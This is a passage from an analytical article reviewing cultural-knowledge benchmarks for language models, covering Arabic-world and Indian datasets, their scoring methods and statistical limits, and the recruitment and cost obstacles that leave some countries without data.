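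BLEnD and CAMeL can't share a table of countries, though. BLEnD has a score for each place, based on answers from people who live there, and higher is better. On CAMeL, lower is better and random guessing gets 50%, but the score compares two blocs, Arab and Western, so JAIS's 51.2% can't be converted into a figure for Morocco. If a country counts as covered only when its own people have supplied answers, CAMeL covers no country. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which sorts Arabic benchmarks by what they measure, likewise lists CAMeL under bias in generated text and puts ArabCulture and parts of Palm, two datasets organised by country, under cultural knowledge.

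*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extends the same design to nine Asian languages and six cultures, with 19,530 entries and 2,173 sentences. Four newer models still preferred the Western entry in 30 to 40% of comparisons, which is better than chance. "Western" in that dataset means Europe, the United States, Canada and Mexico, but not Australia. The dataset groups its four Indian languages under one "Indian" culture, so the problem of large blocs remains.

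### CAMeL-2 and the trouble with Arabic place names

If models favour the West because of their training data, they should do so in any language. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tests this with CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 entries and 367 sentences, all in both Arabic and English. The team dropped the clothing category and used OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to increase the number of Arab places from 1,061 to 23,765.

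The gap mostly disappeared in English. These are results for Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024, when asked to pick out the relevant name or item from a passage:

| | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Football clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
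| Dishes | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

The Cultural Bias Score was also lower in English for every type except food and drink, which models had trouble with in both languages.

Naous and Xu trace much of the problem to Arabic words with more than one meaning. The name of the dish maqluba also means "flipped", and many town names are also everyday adjectives. Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name. "Lasagne", a foreign word spelled out in Arabic script, has only one meaning. This explains why models did worse on Arab names that appear more than a million times in web text than on moderately common ones. The very common names are mostly also ordinary words.

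Other languages that use Arabic script add to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouezzane, for instance, is also the Persian word for "weight". Models also did worst on names that they keep as a single piece when splitting up text, and those with very large Arabic vocabularies, which keep more words whole, had the most trouble.

So part of the 20-point gap in the original study reflects how Arabic works, and would exist even if the training text were perfectly balanced. The effect on a user in Ouezzane is the same whatever the cause, but adding more Moroccan text wouldn't necessarily reduce this part of the gap.

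CAMeL-2 also reports results for individual countries, based on the 100 most frequent place names in each. Llama 3.3 found the names in only 40 to 60% of cases for countries where many of them are also ordinary words. It did best on countries with few such names, like the Comoros, where most come from the Comorian language. The model scored higher on the Comoros than on almost any other Arab country, but this doesn't show that it knows more about Comorian culture.

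### Thirteen countries, one question set each

To compare a model's accuracy on Yemen and Tunisia, researchers need questions about each country. For *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*, Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues (2025) hired two people from each of 13 countries to write the ArabCulture dataset. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) turned that dataset's questions into conversations in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*. In *Palm*, Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues (2025) aimed to cover all 22 members of the Arab League.

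| | ArabCulture, by Sadallah and colleagues | ArabCulture-Dialogue, by Al Kautsar and colleagues | Palm, by Alwajih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 13 | The same 13 | 22 |
| Language | Modern Standard Arabic | Modern Standard Arabic and 13 dialects | Modern Standard Arabic and 10 dialects |
| Format | Choose one of three endings to a two-sentence story | Choose a reply, translate, continue in a given dialect | Open-ended requests with written answers |
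| Size | 3,482 questions | 3,471 dialogues, each in two versions | 17,411 requests |
| Main result | GPT-4o 90%, best open model 80% | About 94% on choosing replies, but the right dialect only about half the time | Best models above 6 out of 10 |

The 13 countries are Saudi Arabia, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates, Syria, Jordan, Palestine, Lebanon, Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Egypt and Sudan. ArabCulture's writers had to have lived in their country for at least ten years and have parents from there. Each wrote 150 short stories on set topics, such as lunch, weddings and traditional games, each with one ending that fits local custom and two that don't. The other writer from the same country then took the test, and the team discarded every question that this person got wrong. The reported human score of 100% is therefore a result of this filtering.

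Each country's writers covered the same topics but wrote their own questions, so scores for different countries aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4o scored at least 97% on Jordan and only 76 to 81% on Tunisia. Between 36% and 46% of all the questions are specific to a single country, depending on which published figures one uses, and these were harder in almost every country. The share is 76% for Yemen and 6% for Jordan, which may look easy mainly because its questions are about customs that its neighbours share.

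The mix of questions also affects the regional results. Sadallah and colleagues call the Levant (Syria, Jordan, Palestine and Lebanon) the most challenging region, which is true for country-specific questions. But those make up only 17% of the Levant's questions, and the published figures for all questions show that it is the easiest region for each of the three best models.

Telling GPT-4o the country and region where a story was set raised its score only from 88.5% to 90%. Some stories give away the location through landmarks or national events, according to the paper. In others, the wrong endings are presumably wrong in most Arab countries. ArabCulture is therefore a good test of whether a model knows Arab customs in general, but a weaker test of whether it can distinguish Tunisian customs from Algerian ones. BLEnD tests that ability more directly because its wrong options come from other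 places.

ArabCulture also casts some doubt on CAMeL's method. Sadallah and colleagues tested models in two ways, by measuring which story ending the model gave the highest probability and by asking it to choose an ending by letter. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 40% on the first test, where guessing would score 33%, and 80% on the second. A model can evidently select the right ending when asked and still not give it the highest probability. The Cultural Bias Score relies on the same kind of probability, so high scores in 2023 may have understated some models' cultural knowledge.

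### Thirteen dialects

Most Arabs don't speak Modern Standard Arabic at home, so a benchmark written in it leaves out the language people usually use in everyday conversation. For ArabCulture-Dialogue, a language model drafted a short conversation from each ArabCulture question. Two native speakers from the relevant country corrected the drafts and rewrote them in their own dialect.

GPT-5 chose the appropriate reply 94.3% of the time in Modern Standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect, so dialect did not impede its understanding. Smaller models had more trouble with dialect. SILMA, an Arabic model with 9 billion parameters, scored 78.3% in Modern Standard Arabic and 71.6% in dialect.

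Writing in dialect was harder. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked for replies in a given country's dialect, a language-identification program recognised the requested dialect in 50.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 45.4% of GPT-5's. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi Researchers Build AI Benchmark Across 13 Arabic Dialects* (2026) reports that North African dialects and Emirati were among the hardest. The exact figures are unreliable, because the program probably mislabels many short replies. It recognised Modern Standard Arabic in only 72 to 76% of the replies that were supposed to be in it, although these models seldom fail to write it when asked.

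The quality ratings are even less reliable, because GPT-5 assigned them. It gave its own translations into dialect an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the native speakers' versions 3.9. Perhaps GPT-5 translates more literally and scores literal translations higher, but ratings that put its Moroccan Arabic above a native speaker's are poor evidence about dialects.

Alwajih and colleagues had found the same weakness in models from 2024. Those models answered dialect prompts in dialect at most about a tenth of the time, and otherwise used formal standard Arabic.

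### Twenty-two countries, on paper

Palm is the only one of these datasets that includes every Arab country. Its 44 authors wrote all the requests, on 20 topics from food and proverbs to geography and history. Three language models then graded other models' answers from 1 to 10, and their grades correlated fairly well with people's (0.76).

Coverage is uneven. Eleven countries have more than 500 requests each, while the other eleven (Algeria, Bahrain, the Comoros, Djibouti, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Oman, Qatar and Somalia) have 1,345 between them, or about 8% of the total. Seven countries had nobody on the team, so people from neighbouring countries wrote their requests. "Neighbouring" fits the Comoros poorly, because it is a group of islands off East Africa and the nearest Arab League member, Somalia, also had nobody on the team.

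GPT-4o scored 7.3 on Djibouti, close to its 7.5 on Syria. But the public test set contains only 11% of Palm. If it contains the same share of each country's requests, Djibouti's score is based on about 14 requests, none of them written by a Djiboutian. The score is very weak evidence of how well GPT-4o handles requests about Djibouti.

### Saudi Arabia and the countries still missing

Several teams have built datasets for Saudi Arabia alone. *SaudiCulture* (2025) has questions about five regions, and Al Kautsar and colleagues cite it as evidence that models struggle with regional customs even within one country. Al-Monef, Alhuzali and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Proverbs*, test Saudi dialects and sayings. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) adds 350 questions, 270 of them newly written. Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, wrote 31 difficult prompts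 in Saudi dialect, on which four leading models scored between 43% and 53%. The models seldom stated outright falsehoods, but more often missed the tone or the implied meaning.

Saudi Arabia is now one of the best-covered countries in the Arab world. *Tahakom* justifies its questions by calling the country critically underrepresented, which may have been fair compared with the United States. New datasets also tend to cover the same countries as earlier ones. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) collects etiquette rules for the same 13 countries as ArabCulture. Its sources include travel blogs and advice from the American, British and Canadian governments, so it adds little from residents of the 13 countries.

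Taking these datasets together with BLEnD and its extension, the 22 countries fall into three groups:

| Best data available | Countries |
|---|---|
| Parallel questions, with answers from residents | Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia |
| Separate questions, written by residents | Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Mauritania, Oman, Palestine, Sudan, Syria, Tunisia, United Arab Emirates, Yemen |
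| About 100 requests in Palm, written by people from other countries | Bahrain, Comoros, Djibouti, Iraq, Qatar, Somalia |

Kuwait and Oman are barely in the second group, with about 100 requests each. Sadallah and colleagues left out Mauritania, Somalia and the Comoros because they had trouble finding annotators there. Palm did find people in Mauritania, which has more than 500 requests.

Iraq is the most striking absence. Sadallah and colleagues prioritized countries with large populations and report covering 82% of the Arab world's population, but Iraq accounts for roughly half of the remaining 18%. CultureForest and CultureLens include items on Iraq, with answers taken from the Australian Cultural Atlas. No dataset in the table has a question written or answered by a team member or annotator recruited from Iraq, although Iraq has more people than Morocco or Saudi Arabia.

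## CulturalBench and INDICA: many countries, or many regions of one

Adding a country such as Iraq to a dataset takes money that could instead pay for more questions about the countries already in it. Two teams made opposite choices with about the same number of responses. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had five people check each of a little over 3,000 questions, for about 15,000 responses across 45 countries and regions. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,275 responses, all from India. The Indian responses probably took longer to give, since people typed their answers and the CulturalBench checkers only ticked boxes.

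### Writing questions to beat a model

The later version of CulturalBench, from 2025, has 1,696 questions, all in English. The question writers came up with ideas by thinking about how their own culture differs from mainstream American culture. A Singaporean might recall that people there reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. A language model turned the idea into a question with four options. The writer then tried the question on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model, and could keep revising it to make it harder. The instructions suggested tricks such as adding a "not" or including a wrong option that would be right in the United States. For a question about when young Germans start drinking alcohol, one suggested wrong option was 21.

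Writers could pick any topic, because Chiu and colleagues thought a fixed list would miss what is particular to each place. This avoids the main weakness of BLEnD's shared templates, but the mix of topics differs from region to region. For example, 14 of the 36 questions about Italy are about food, while 10 of the 42 about Israel are about religion. Comparing a model's scores on the two countries therefore partly compares its knowledge of food with its knowledge of religion.

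Revising also changes how hard the questions are. In a pilot study, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 61% to 50% as writers revised their questions up to ten times. If Peruvian writers kept revising and Canadian writers stopped early, a model could score ten points lower on Peru just because the questions about Peru were harder.

The models did best on North America, averaging 57.9% in the harder of the benchmark's two formats, and worst on the Middle East, averaging 37.8%. Missing knowledge probably explains part of this 20-point gap. Some of it may also come from the instructions, which encouraged using American answers as tempting wrong options, something that isn't possible in questions about Americans.

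### What the five checkers removed

Chiu and colleagues recruited five checkers for each region through Prolific, selecting them by nationality and where they had lived before age 18. The checkers ticked every option they thought correct, or said they didn't know or that no option was right. A question was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. Just over half of the questions passed.

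This rule is good at removing mistakes, but it also removes customs that vary within a country. If a share $p$ of the population would tick a given answer, the chance that at least four of five checkers tick it is

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

An answer that 90% of people would select passes 92% of the time, compared with 34% for an answer that 60% would select. CulturalBench's 46 questions about India are therefore mostly about things that Indians from different places agree on.

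The team made an exception for the United Kingdom and the United States, because Prolific's filters could select groups within those countries. When a question about a Welsh custom failed because most of the British checkers knew nothing about it, the team asked people living in Wales. Prolific had no such filters for most other places, so the team could not recheck a question about a custom found only in Kerala in the same way.

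### Easy and Hard

The same 1,696 questions come in two formats. In CulturalBench-Easy, the model picks one of four options. In CulturalBench-Hard, it is given the options one at a time and labels each true or false, and the answer counts as correct only if all four labels are right.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.25% |
| Aya 8B, a small model | 64.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 60.5% |
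| o1, the best model tested | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| People | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Chiu and colleagues report that models scored from 28.7% to 61.5% on CulturalBench-Hard, although their full results also list Mixtral 8x7B at 21.2%. All 29 models tested are now out of date.

The Hard format exists because models can guess well on Easy. Chiu and colleagues got 40.4% right by ignoring the question and choosing the option closest in meaning to the country's name, as measured by a text-embedding model. Chopsticks are associated with China whatever the question is, much as kimchi is associated with Korea in BLEnD's multiple-choice format.

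Much of the drop from 89.6% to 61.4% could come from the stricter scoring alone, since o1 has to judge all four options correctly to get a question right. If it judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get $0.885^4$, or about 61%, of the questions right. The drop therefore doesn't mean that o1 was guessing on all the questions it lost under the stricter scoring.

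Some questions also become ambiguous when the options appear one at a time. One asks for a popular way for South Africans to relax in both summer and winter, and its options include going for a braai and hosting a backyard barbecue. The braai is clearly the better answer when the two appear together. But a braai is a barbecue, so a model shown only the barbecue option could reasonably call it true, and would presumably be marked wrong.

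The human score is the same in both formats, so it probably comes from the checkers' original answers and not from a separate test. If so, the filter guarantees a high score, much as it did for ArabCulture.

The models averaged 20.9% on the 142 questions that have more than one correct answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually eat with (both chopsticks and spoons may be right), and 49.6% on the rest. People's scores on the two groups differed by only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models settle too readily on a single answer. Branco and colleagues blame the questions, because statements about what a people "usually" does have exceptions and invite stereotypes. Both explanations may be right, but these questions account for little of the benchmark's difficulty, since removing them would raise the average score only from about 47% to 50%.

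CulturalBench's questions are in English, so Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the language matters. They had the 149 questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong translated into Chinese, and GPT-4o's score on Hard fell from 62.4% to 57.0%, a difference of eight questions. They take this as support for using English. That seems fair for these three places, but models handle Chinese much better than Shona, for example, so the result doesn't show how much language would matter in Zimbabwe.

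### How precise a score from 38 questions can be

Even if all the questions were equally hard, a score for a single region would be rather imprecise. Suppose that a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, and that the questions are a random sample of those somebody could have asked about the region. The margin of error at 95% confidence is then

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CulturalBench averages about 38 questions per region. If a model scores 60% on one region's questions, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.24/38}$, or about 16 points. Its score on all possible questions about that region could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 76%.

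| Number of questions | Example | Margin at a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The smallest region in CulturalBench | 23 points |
| 38 | The average region in CulturalBench | 16 points |
| 59 | China, the largest in CulturalBench | 13 points |
| 500 | One place in BLEnD | 4 points |
| 1,696 | All of CulturalBench | 2 points |

The uncertainty is larger when comparing two regions, because both scores are imprecise. With 38 questions each, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points, so 60% on one region and 45% on another could easily be chance. With 38 questions for each of 45 regions, a model whose true accuracy was 60% in every region would still typically score about 35 points higher on its best region than on its worst.

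CulturalBench has 34 questions about Nigeria, the only country in its West Africa group. On the CulturalBench-Hard version of these questions, GPT-4o scored 73.5% and o1 scored 52.9%, even though o1 did slightly better overall. The gap of more than 20 points amounts to seven questions.

Reducing the margin of error on the difference between two regions' scores to 10 points would take about 185 questions per region. For 45 regions, that is more than 8,000 questions, nearly five times as many as CulturalBench has. Pooling neighbouring regions requires fewer questions. The 243 questions about East Asia give a pooled score with a margin of about 6 points, but Japan and Taiwan then share that score.

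The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions were included, not for differences in difficulty between regions. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't reduce those differences.

CulturalBench is much better suited to comparing models, because every model gets the same questions, so a gap between two models' scores on a region can't be explained by that region having harder questions. For example, Chiu and colleagues found that companies' models weren't the best on questions about the companies' own regions. Mistral Large, from a French company, scored 44.6% on the 130 questions about Western Europe, while GPT-4o scored 56.2%.

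CulturalBench's wide coverage is also useful because it includes Nepal, Peru and Zimbabwe, which the BLEnD surveys have never covered. Even 30 or 40 questions are enough to detect a complete failure. If a model that scores 60% elsewhere scored 15% on Zimbabwe, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But CulturalBench covers only five African countries (Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe), so aiming for breadth did not close the gaps in Africa.

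### The same questions in five regions of India

Madhusudan and colleagues divided India into North, South, East, West and Central for their dataset, INDICA. They recruited five people from each region who had spent most of their lives there, and each person answered 611 questions in writing. The topics came from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, a classification that anthropologists use to compare societies. The researchers wrote sample questions, had GPT-4 generate more in the same style, and checked them, so the local participants supplied only the answers.

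These are some of the questions with the answers that each region agreed on:

| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift to new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| Auspicious fabric for celebrations | Silk | Silk and cotton | No agreement | Silk | Silk |
| When shops most often offer discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
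| Whether cars may have tinted windows | No | No | No | No | No |

INDICA measured agreement first within regions and then between them. It counted a region as having an answer only if at least four of its five people gave answers with the same meaning. Of the 611 questions, 515 had an answer in at least one region, which produced 1,630 regional question-answer pairs. INDICA then compared the regions' answers and counted them as the same only if they described exactly the same practice, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" count as a disagreement.

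GPT-4o made the first judgement at each step, and people reviewed it. They overruled it in 7.6% of cases within regions and 28.9% of cases between regions, so the human review was necessary. The two reviewers agreed perfectly on the judgements within regions. That is unusual over thousands of judgements about meaning, and it may be because both had already seen GPT-4o's verdict.

Of the 515 questions, 132 had an answer from all five regions. The other 383 drop out because at least one region had no answer of its own. All five answers matched for 52 of the 132, which gives the paper's main figure of 39.4%. Madhusudan and colleagues describe this as the share of questions on which all regions agree, but the 52 are only 10% of the full set.

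| Share of the 515 questions with an answer | |
|---|---|
| West | 68.7% |
| Central | 67.6% |
| North | 63.3% |
| South | 63.3% |
| East | 53.6% |

These shares complicate the paper's conclusion that everyday cultural knowledge in India is regional rather than national. People within East India did not agree on nearly half of the questions. Some of that variation may reflect differences in state, religion, caste, or city versus village life, which the study does not separate. South India alone includes speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu.

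The strict matching rule also increases the number of regional differences. Bangles are a kind of jewellery, so North and South may not differ much in what they give new parents. Agreement between pairs of regions varies little, from 60.1% for South and East to 68.3% for North and Central. If geography explained most of the disagreement, neighbouring regions would probably agree far more often than distant ones. Comparing two five-person panels from the same region would help test this. If two panels from South India matched on only 70% of questions, much of the apparent difference between regions would come from small panels and loose wording.

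Still, some differences are real. Asked about games at harvest festivals, South Indians named *jallikattu*, in which men try to hold on to a bull, while people in Central India named kite flying. People from all five regions agreed on only two of the 109 questions about festivals and rituals (1.8%), compared with 22.6% of those about traffic and transport, which national rules help to standardise. A single answer key for India would therefore suit questions about traffic better than those about festivals.

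### Which region's answers models give

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. When the question named the region, 13.4% to 20.9% of each model's answers were fully correct, and most of the rest were partly correct. The team concludes that models lack knowledge specific to each region.

The scores are weaker evidence of that than they look. The team examined 100 of Claude's partly correct answers and found that 89 included more than the accepted answer. For example, the accepted answer about colours to avoid in West India is that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. A model that also mentions mourning and the new moon gets half a mark, even if people in West India do avoid black then. Only 10.6% to 17.8% of answers were entirely wrong. The share of fully correct answers also differed by only 3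 to 5 points between regions.

A second test left out the region. It used the 79 questions on which the regions gave at least three different answers, and the models chose between those answers without being told where each came from. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time.

| Region | How often the eight models chose its answer |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
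| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
| West | 12.9–17.7% |

Every model chose Central and North Indian answers more often than expected. Madhusudan and colleagues report that the imbalance is highly significant for each model, but they ran each question 30 times and appear to have counted every run as separate evidence. Repeating a question shows what a model tends to answer, but it doesn't add a new custom to the test. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, the margin of error around the expected 20% would be about 9 percentage points, wide enough to include most of the results in the table. The eight models' results aren't independent of each other either, because the models answered the same 79 questions and share much of their training text.

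The 20% baseline is also uncertain because regions with the same answer split the credit. In the question about new parents, East and West share "clothes". A model picking at random among the four options would give East and West 12.5% each and the other three regions 25% each. If West India shared its answers more often than other regions did, some of its low score would come from this rule.

The lean is plausible because Hindi, the main language of the northern and central states, has far more text online than languages such as Odia or Kannada. Madhusudan and colleagues also point to the influence of Bollywood, which they place in North and Central India. But Bollywood is in Mumbai, in West India, the region with the lowest scores, so its location doesn't support their argument. Its films may still spread northern customs, since they are in Hindi.

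### IndQA: expert questions in twelve languages

A third approach is to have experts write the questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a set of 2,278 questions written and reviewed by 261 Indian specialists, including a chess grandmaster, a Tamil poet and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. Everyday life is one of its ten subjects, which also include architecture, law and literature. The questions are in ten of India's 22 official languages, plus English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The set doesn't include Assamese, the only Indian language in BLEnD.

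The answers are too long for a program to match against a list, so the experts wrote a rubric for each question that lists what a good answer should include or avoid and how many points each item is worth. Another model checks the answer against the rubric. For example, if a question about a wedding custom has four criteria worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, an answer that meets only the first and last gets 5 out of 10, or 50%. This handles long answers better than INDICA's scoring does, because extra detail loses no points unless an expert has listed it as something to avoid.

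OpenAI tried the draft questions on its own strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of them failed. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation website, gives the scores published when IndQA came out in November 2025:

| Company | Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Thinking (High) | 34.9% |
| OpenAI | o3 (High) | 28.1% |
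| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 20.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking | 34.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 29.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 28.5% |

These models are all at least a generation old by now, and current ones may well do much better.

GPT-5's score of 34.9% covers only the questions left after filtering, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could answer only a third of questions about Indian culture. If experts wrote 1,000 questions and the models answered 700 of them well, the score would describe only the other 300. The filter also makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because it removed questions that OpenAI's models could answer but not those that only Google's could. OpenAI acknowledges that this could put its own models at a disadvantage. GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro might have been larger on an unfiltered set.

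OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to compare languages, because each language has its own questions. It plans to use the set to track its models' progress over time, and the design suits that purpose well.

### What a single score for India hides

Each of these datasets represents India differently. BLEnD represents it with five people from Assam, CulturalBench with 46 questions that passed a national vote, and IndQA with an average over difficult questions in 12 languages, about 190 per language. A model could reasonably get three very different scores for India, all of them valid.

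An average can also hide a model's weak regions. Suppose one model scores 70% on North and Central India and 40% on the other three regions, and another scores 52% everywhere. Both average 52%, but the first would be much less useful to somebody in Chennai or Kolkata. INDICA can be used to find such a gap because it has the same questions for every region, with 276 to 354 answers in each.

On INDICA, though, the models' knowledge was fairly even across regions when the question named one. The unevenness appeared when the question didn't name a region. Similarly, when Arif and colleagues removed country names from their questions, models assumed an English-speaking setting. A test that always names the place, as BLEnD does, would miss this problem.

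*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that no Indian-language benchmark has become standard among Indian developers. Sarvam AI reports results on IndiVibe, while BharatGen reports results on SANSKRITI and MILU, so readers can't tell from these results which model knows more about India. In August 2026, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform to evaluate models under Indian conditions, including dialects and cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). It could become a common standard if developers adopt it.

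A test of one country can separate models clearly. On *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark that combines text with other material such as images, Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 61.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 52.2%. But like the single-country sets for Korea and Indonesia, *PUMA* can't show whether a model answers questions about Poland more accurately than questions about India.

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest repeating their method in other large countries, and outline how it would work in six regions of China, which would take about 18,000 responses. Applying the method to all 45 of CulturalBench's countries and regions, with five parts in each, would take nearly 690,000 responses, far beyond the budget of any dataset described so far.

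It would be cheaper to start with the questions that CulturalBench threw out. Its checkers failed to agree on about 1,300 of them. Many of these are probably bad questions, but others may have failed because the right answer varies by region. Asking those again in each region, as Chiu and colleagues did for Wales, would focus spending on the customs that a national answer key is most likely to get wrong.

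## Why data from some regions is scarce: recruitment, money and sources

To collect answers from a new place, a team has to find people who grew up there, give them a reason to take part, and have somebody check what they write. Researchers usually attribute a country's absence to trouble with one of these steps or to a lack of written material about the country. Project records support some of these explanations much better than others.

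### Where recruitment platforms operate

For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues hired annotators through Prolific for eight of the 16 places. They couldn't find suitable people on crowdsourcing platforms for the other eight (Algeria, Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, North Korea, Northern Nigeria, South Korea and West Java), so they recruited five people directly for each. For the 2026 extension, Ousidhoum and colleagues used Prolific only for Japan, France and Australia. Language leads found the annotators for the remaining places themselves, because few native speakers of those languages are on the platform.

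Prolific's rules explain part of this. Its *Verifying your identity FAQ* lists the 40 countries and territories where participants can normally live. None is in Africa, Central Asia, South Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. Of the four regions with the most empty cells in the 2026 audit, only Central America has a country on the list, Mexico. An earlier list had 36 entries, and the four additions (Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates) are all wealthy. Prolific says in its *Participant FAQs* that it excludes some countries because restrictions and regulations prevent it from reliably verifying identity documents there.

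Other platforms may not fill the gap. User Interviews, which finds participants for user research rather than annotation, accepts people from India and Malaysia, but from only one African country, South Africa, and one Caribbean location, Puerto Rico.

Still, a country's presence on Prolific doesn't reliably indicate whether it has data. Researchers have built many benchmarks for India, China and Indonesia, which Prolific doesn't support. CultureForest, CultureLens and CulturALL each cover many countries, but none includes Norway, Finland or Switzerland, which are on Prolific's list. Irish, Basque and Swedish speakers mostly live in supported countries, yet the extension's language leads had to find them directly. The lack of a platform is a well-documented obstacle, but teams with local contacts regularly get around it.

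### Crowds and fixed panels

The two ways of recruiting produced very different groups of annotators. BLEnD had 618 people from the eight Prolific places and 40 from the other eight:

| Place | Recruited through | People | Lived there all their lives | Master's degree or doctorate | Answers listed per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Prolific | 87 | 55% | 18% | 4.4 |
| Greece | Prolific | 86 | 86% | 34% | 3.7 |
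| China | Prolific | 59 | 2% | 54% | 4.1 |
| Iran | Prolific | 50 | 8% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Indonesia | Prolific | 40 | 5% | 48% | 4.3 |
| Ethiopia | Direct contact | 5 | 100% | 80% | 2.6 |
| Northern Nigeria | Direct contact | 5 | 80% | 20% | 2.7 |
| North Korea | Direct contact | 5 | 0% | 60% | 3.6 |

Every question was meant to get answers from five people, but on Prolific the five varied between questions. Each Prolific task had 30 questions, so the 87 Americans gave about 29 responses each. In Ethiopia, the same five people answered all 500 questions.

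Only one of the 59 Chinese annotators had always lived in China. People from an unsupported country can join Prolific if they live in a supported one, so most of the Chinese, Iranian and Indonesian annotators had probably emigrated. About half of them had a postgraduate degree. BLEnD required them all to have spent at least half their lives in their home country, but someone who left Tehran eight years ago may not know what children there do after school now. CulturalBench also found its checkers from Nepal and Zimbabwe on Prolific, and many of them may live abroad too.

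Direct recruitment brought in people with closer ties to the place, but so few that their personal characteristics matter a lot. The five Ethiopians were all men, the five Assamese were all women, and the annotators for Azerbaijan and West Java were all under 30. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that annotators for a country sometimes came from the same locality.

How people were recruited may also have affected the scores. The answer lists average 4.0 entries per question for the eight places recruited through Prolific and 3.1 for the eight recruited directly. Differences in agreement don't explain this gap very well, because about three of the five people gave the top answer in both China and Ethiopia, yet the Chinese lists are much longer. A more likely reason is that people who fill in a spreadsheet of 500 questions leave the optional second and third answers blank more often than people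 who answer 30. The local checkers may also have merged answers differently. Shorter lists make the short-answer test stricter for most of the directly recruited places, though not for Assam, which has the longest lists of all.

When an annotator didn't know an answer, the procedure was to discard the response and ask someone else, but with a fixed panel of exactly five, there was presumably nobody else to ask. This would help explain the gaps in the data from Northern Nigeria, where people said they didn't know almost twice per question on average.

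### North Korea as the extreme case

Outsiders can't openly recruit people in North Korea, so the team relaxed its rule on how long annotators must have lived in the country. Three of the five North Korean annotators had spent less than half their lives there. Two of the five were in their forties and three in their fifties. Every other place had at least one author who was a native speaker from there, but for North Korea the team worked with a South Korean researcher who studies the North's variety of Korean.

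Some of the answers may therefore be decades out of date. A person aged 50 in 2024 who had spent less than half her life in North Korea probably left before 2000. She may remember that time well, but BLEnD's questions are about the present. A model with accurate recent information could lose marks for contradicting her, which may account for some of the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two Koreas.

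BLEnD covers North Korea but not Jamaica, Kazakhstan or Cameroon. Covering North Korea took five people and a researcher with the right expertise. Finding five lifelong residents of Jamaica should be far easier, so the difficulty of finding annotators is unlikely to be the main reason that Jamaica has no data.

### The price of one more place

Adding a new place to BLEnD requires answers from five people to each of 500 questions, or 2,500 responses. The cost of these responses is hard to work out from published papers. Myung and colleagues paid more than Prolific's ethical standards require, and Ousidhoum and colleagues paid more than the local minimum wage, but neither group gives an amount. In BLEnD's author checklist, Myung and colleagues answer "yes" to whether the paper reports hourly wages and total spending, but the appendix they cite contains no amounts.

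Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* that 2,024 benchmark papers from 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million. They multiplied the number of examples by an assumed cost of ten cents each. The total implies about 110 million examples, or 54,000 per paper, and many of those must have come from existing text. At ten cents per response, the answers needed to add a place to BLEnD would cost $250, and an annotator who needed a minute for each answer would earn $6 an hour.

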